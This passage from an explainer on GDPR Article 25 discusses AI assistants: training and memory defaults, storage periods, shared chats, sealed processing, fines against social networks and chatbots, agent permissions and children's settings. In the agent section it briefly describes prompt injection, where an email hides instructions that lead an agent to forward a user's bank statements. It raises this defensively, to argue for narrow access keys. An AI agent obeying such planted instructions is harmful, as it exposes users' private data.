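| Storage | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days after deletion | 18 months, or up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |
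| Memory of earlier chats | On in most countries | Optional for paying users | On where available |

Anthropic had changed its default only that August. Previously, it trained on consumers' conversations only if the consumer gave feedback or its safety systems flagged a chat. It then showed existing users a screen with a large button to accept the new terms and a smaller training switch that was already on.

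When OpenAI extended memory of past chats to free accounts in June 2025, it varied the default by region. Users in the European Economic Area had to turn the feature on, while most others who already used memory received it automatically. OpenAI could evidently offer the product with the stricter default.

All three companies said they did not train on business customers' conversations by default. If a hospital buys a business account, the assistant's operator is usually only the hospital's processor. This protection does not cover a patient's letter that an employee pastes into a personal account, even if the underlying model is the same.

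### How many people change a default

Companies that offer AI assistants seldom publish how many users turn off training on their data, so the best evidence comes from other settings. In an experiment published in 2002, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about further health surveys. The share who agreed was 48% when people had to tick a box to take part and 96% when they had to tick a box to stay out. The wording of the two boxes also differed, so the default does not explain the whole gap.

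A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues of 58 experiments on defaults found a considerable effect on average, but the size of the effect varied widely between experiments. The percentages for health surveys therefore cannot predict how many people would opt out of having their data used for AI training.

A low opt-out rate does not show that users agree. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. noyb, which campaigns against that use, commissioned the survey, and people may state stricter preferences in a survey than they act on. Even with these limits, the result makes it hard to treat a failure to opt out as approval.

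The software company could ask a random sample of users whether the app trains on their conversations and whether they want it to. If most answer the first question incorrectly, the company can infer almost nothing about their wishes from their failure to opt out.

### Storage, memory and shared conversations

Article 25(2) does not specify a storage period in days. Anna may want to reread an answer next month, so a visible history can justify storing the conversation after the app has answered. That reason applies only to the copy she can see. Copies for detecting abuse, fixing faults or training each need their own purpose and deletion date. A reasonable default for the app would be to delete conversations after, for example, 90 days and let users mark those they want to keep.

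A court can order a company to keep data past the company's own deletion period, but only if the company stored the data in the first place. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve many chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied to new data from May until late September.

Unlike chat history, which lets a user reread past conversations, memory lets the assistant draw on them in later ones. If a user mentions porphyria once, the assistant might bring it up when she asks for a recipe in front of a colleague. People who choose an assistant because it remembers them can reasonably see memory as part of the service, but someone who only wants a quick answer hasn't chosen to be remembered. Saving a fact only when the user asks would suit both groups.

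In *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* (2026), Hahn and Alva argue that users need controls at the point where they use the product, because a privacy notice is not enough on its own. They recommend memory dashboards and technical limits on which memories an assistant may use and on whether data can move between contexts.

The rule on shared conversations is stricter, because Article 25(2) expressly requires the individual's intervention before personal data become public. Two incidents from 2025 show what can count as intervention. ChatGPT users could tick a box that let search engines find a chat they had shared, but OpenAI removed the option after very personal chats appeared in Google's results. Forbes reported in August that Google had also indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button created a public page without warning users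 that search engines might list it.

OpenAI could at least show that its users had ticked a box. A Grok user who sent a link to one friend had not decided to publish the conversation, so Grok's sharing design is very difficult to reconcile with the article. By default, shared links should expire and stay out of search engines.

### Processing on the device or in sealed servers

If a model runs on Anna's phone, the company need not receive her question. Recital 69 of the AI Act mentions bringing algorithms to the data only for training, but the idea also works when people use a model. A tester can partly verify that the question stays on the phone by switching off the network connection, checking that the app still answers, and then recording what the phone sends once it is back online. However, phones can run only fairly small models, and a wrong answer about a painkiller could harm Anna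 more than a data leak would.

Apple devices handle simpler requests themselves and send harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a server system introduced in 2024. Before sending a request, the device checks a signed statement about the software running on the server, and encrypts the request so that only servers with publicly logged software can read it. Apple says that the servers keep nothing after answering and that even its own administrators cannot see the request. Google and Meta announced systems with similar aims in 2025.

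Researchers can download the server software that Apple publishes, run it in a test environment and compare it with the public log. This lets them check whether the published program contains, for example, a function that stores requests. They still have to trust Apple's hardware and the software on the phone that carries out the check. Attacks on other trusted hardware showed that a correct program does not help if someone can extract the keys from the machine.

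Sealed processing mainly limits accessibility and storage. If an assistant reads Anna's entire mailbox on a sealed server to find one appointment, nobody at the company sees her messages, but the assistant has still processed far more data than the task required.

### Fines and decisions under Article 25

The largest fines concern social networks. The table below separates the sums for Article 25 from those that also cover other articles. The status of appeals in the Irish cases is as of April 2026.

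| Decision | Facts | Paragraphs of Article 25 | Fine | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Ireland, 2022 | Children's accounts were public by default | 1 and 2 | €405 million, including other articles | Appeal pending |
| Facebook scraping, Ireland, 2022 | Outsiders collected data on over 500 million users | 1 and 2 | €265 million, all under Article 25 | Appeal pending |
| TikTok, Ireland, 2023 | Children's accounts were public by default | 1 and 2 | €345 million, including other articles | Appeal pending |
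| Facebook tokens, Ireland, 2024 | Access keys opened entire profiles | 1 and 2 | €240 million of €251 million | Appeal pending |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | ChatGPT had no age verification | 1 | €15 million, including other articles | Annulled on jurisdiction |
| Replika, Italy, 2025 | A companion chatbot had no age verification | 1 | €5 million, including other articles | Under appeal in May 2025 |

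Computer Weekly (2023) reported that TikTok's default settings let anyone watch videos that children posted. Comments were also public, and anyone could use the features for reusing a child's video. TikTok also let adults link their accounts to a child's without checking that they were the child's parent or guardian. Of the €345 million fine, €180 million was for informing users poorly, according to IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data*. TikTok's later €530 million fine concerned transferring data to China and informing users about those transfers, as Arthur Cox notes, so it does not belong in the table.

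The Facebook token case is closer to AI products. A token is a coded key that a system uses to determine what its holder may open. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* explains that a video uploader, combined with two other features, generated a token with full access to another user's profile. In September 2018, outsiders used scripts to exploit this and reached about 29 million accounts, around 3 million of them in the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

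The DPC fined Meta €130 million under Article 25(1) for not designing the processing to be secure, and another €110 million under Article 25(2) because the tokens gave "unnecessarily broad access" for their task. The duty to protect data by default therefore also covers permissions that users never see.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has collected little of this money. Its *Fines* register, updated on 20 April 2026, lists over €4 billion in fines and about €20 million collected, roughly 0.5%. An Irish fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. In the scraping case, Meta has also challenged the constitutionality of the law that lets the DPC impose such fines. According to Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines will not be heard until after EU*, that case had to wait for a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a WhatsApp case.

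On 18 March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the Italian data protection authority's entire order against OpenAI without ruling on the merits, including whether ChatGPT's missing age checks violated Article 25(1). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that Ireland's DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, but the Italian authority did not issue its decision until November. The court held that the Italian authority should have transferred the case to Ireland. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* notes that other authorities had already sent their files to Ireland, which can now take up the allegations.

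*How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had opened an investigation into X and Grok, bringing its active large-scale investigations into X to five.

Authorities may soon issue fines more consistently. Guidelines that the EDPB published for consultation in September 2026 set a strong presumption in favour of a fine unless the infringement is minor. The Belgian authority's reprimand in November shows how much discretion national authorities still exercise.

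For AI products, the Irish decisions give clear guidance on public-by-default accounts and overly broad access keys, unless a court rules otherwise. They do not decide whether a company may train on conversations by default, how long it may keep them or when memory may be on by default. The two Italian decisions do not answer these questions either, because both applied Article 25(1), on data protection by design, to age checks and neither found a breach of Article 25(2).

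### What an agent may reach

An agent is an assistant that can act, for instance by searching a mailbox, changing a calendar or sending a message. Suppose Anna asks hers to move a clinic appointment and tell her daughter the new time:

| | Broad access | Access the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | All 20,000 messages | Messages from the clinic in the last 30 days |
| Calendar | Read and change every entry | See free times for two weeks and change one appointment |
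| Contacts | The whole address book | The daughter's entry |
| Sending | Any message to anyone | Two drafts that Anna approves |
| Duration | Until Anna withdraws access | Until the task ends |

The reasoning in the Facebook token case supports the right-hand column. Access to the whole mailbox is broader than necessary for finding one appointment, even if nobody misuses it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why such limits are hard to set in advance. The user chooses the goal but the agent chooses how to pursue it, so it can act in unexpected ways. The agent may bring in other agents or tools, and the company offering it may not know about risks that another firm built into the model. The paper concludes that rules that rely on people to foresee and control risks may become increasingly unworkable.

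A company can limit what an agent may open even if it cannot predict what the agent will do, which is a reason to give the agent narrower access. The limit must be in the mail system or the access key, where the agent cannot change it. An instruction in the prompt to read only the clinic's messages is weaker, because an email might contain hidden instructions to forward Anna's bank statements (an attack called prompt injection). If the key opens only the clinic's messages, the agent cannot forward the statements even if it follows those instructions.

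If an AI agent asks for permission too often, people can learn to approve its requests without reading them. The user could instead approve read access once for a whole task, and the agent would ask again only before it sends or deletes something, makes a payment or uses a new source. Hahn and Alva suggest testing whether an agent accesses data outside its task, and whether the company can later reconstruct what the agent opened and why.

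Anna's choices also affect the friends whose messages are in her mailbox, who probably do not know that an agent can read what they wrote. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised this problem in its December statement. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or other personalised tools extracted from private messages, but they committed not to do so after talks with the DPC.

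Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) considers training on private communications a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Letting one user opt out would not change this, because the friends who message her could not opt out themselves. The DPC's statement is not a formal decision and does not cite Article 25, but it gives developers a clear default, which is not to train on private messages at all. More cases are likely, since Woollacott reports that the DPC expects AI agents to take up more of its time.

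### Children

Children are less able to judge how a setting will affect them later. In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026), Addae, Rogachova and colleagues warn that chatbots designed to seem friendly can encourage children to reveal too much, and that parents often lack the information to protect them.

Replika offered users a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. Its maker, Luka, said that minors were excluded, but until February 2023 it had no way to check users' ages, according to the Italian authority's summary of its decision. The authority found that the age checks introduced later had several defects. In its press release, it also announced a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model, including any anonymisation or pseudonymisation.

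Age checks conflict with data minimisation, because a company that asks for identity documents collects more data about everyone. The TikTok case left open how much checking Article 25 requires. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* records that Italy's authority objected when the DPC proposed to find TikTok's age verification compliant. The EDPB expressed serious doubts about TikTok's checks but lacked enough information to find an infringement.

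A company can avoid part of the conflict by giving every user the settings that suit a child: no training on their data, no memory, no public links and no connected accounts. It then needs to check a user's age only when they want to turn on a riskier function. This does not work for a product like Replika, where the conversation itself may be unsuitable for children.

A child may not be able to change a default without a parent. Where an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though national law can lower that age to as low as 13. In a country where the limit is 16, a 14-year-old could not validly consent to training on their data without a parent's authorisation.

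Turning everything off by default can also make a product worse for the child. A mathematics tutor that stores nothing between lessons cannot take into account that a pupil struggled with fractions in earlier ones. The developer could store a short list of topics and results and delete the conversations, which may contain private details, such as the pupil mentioning that her parents are separating.
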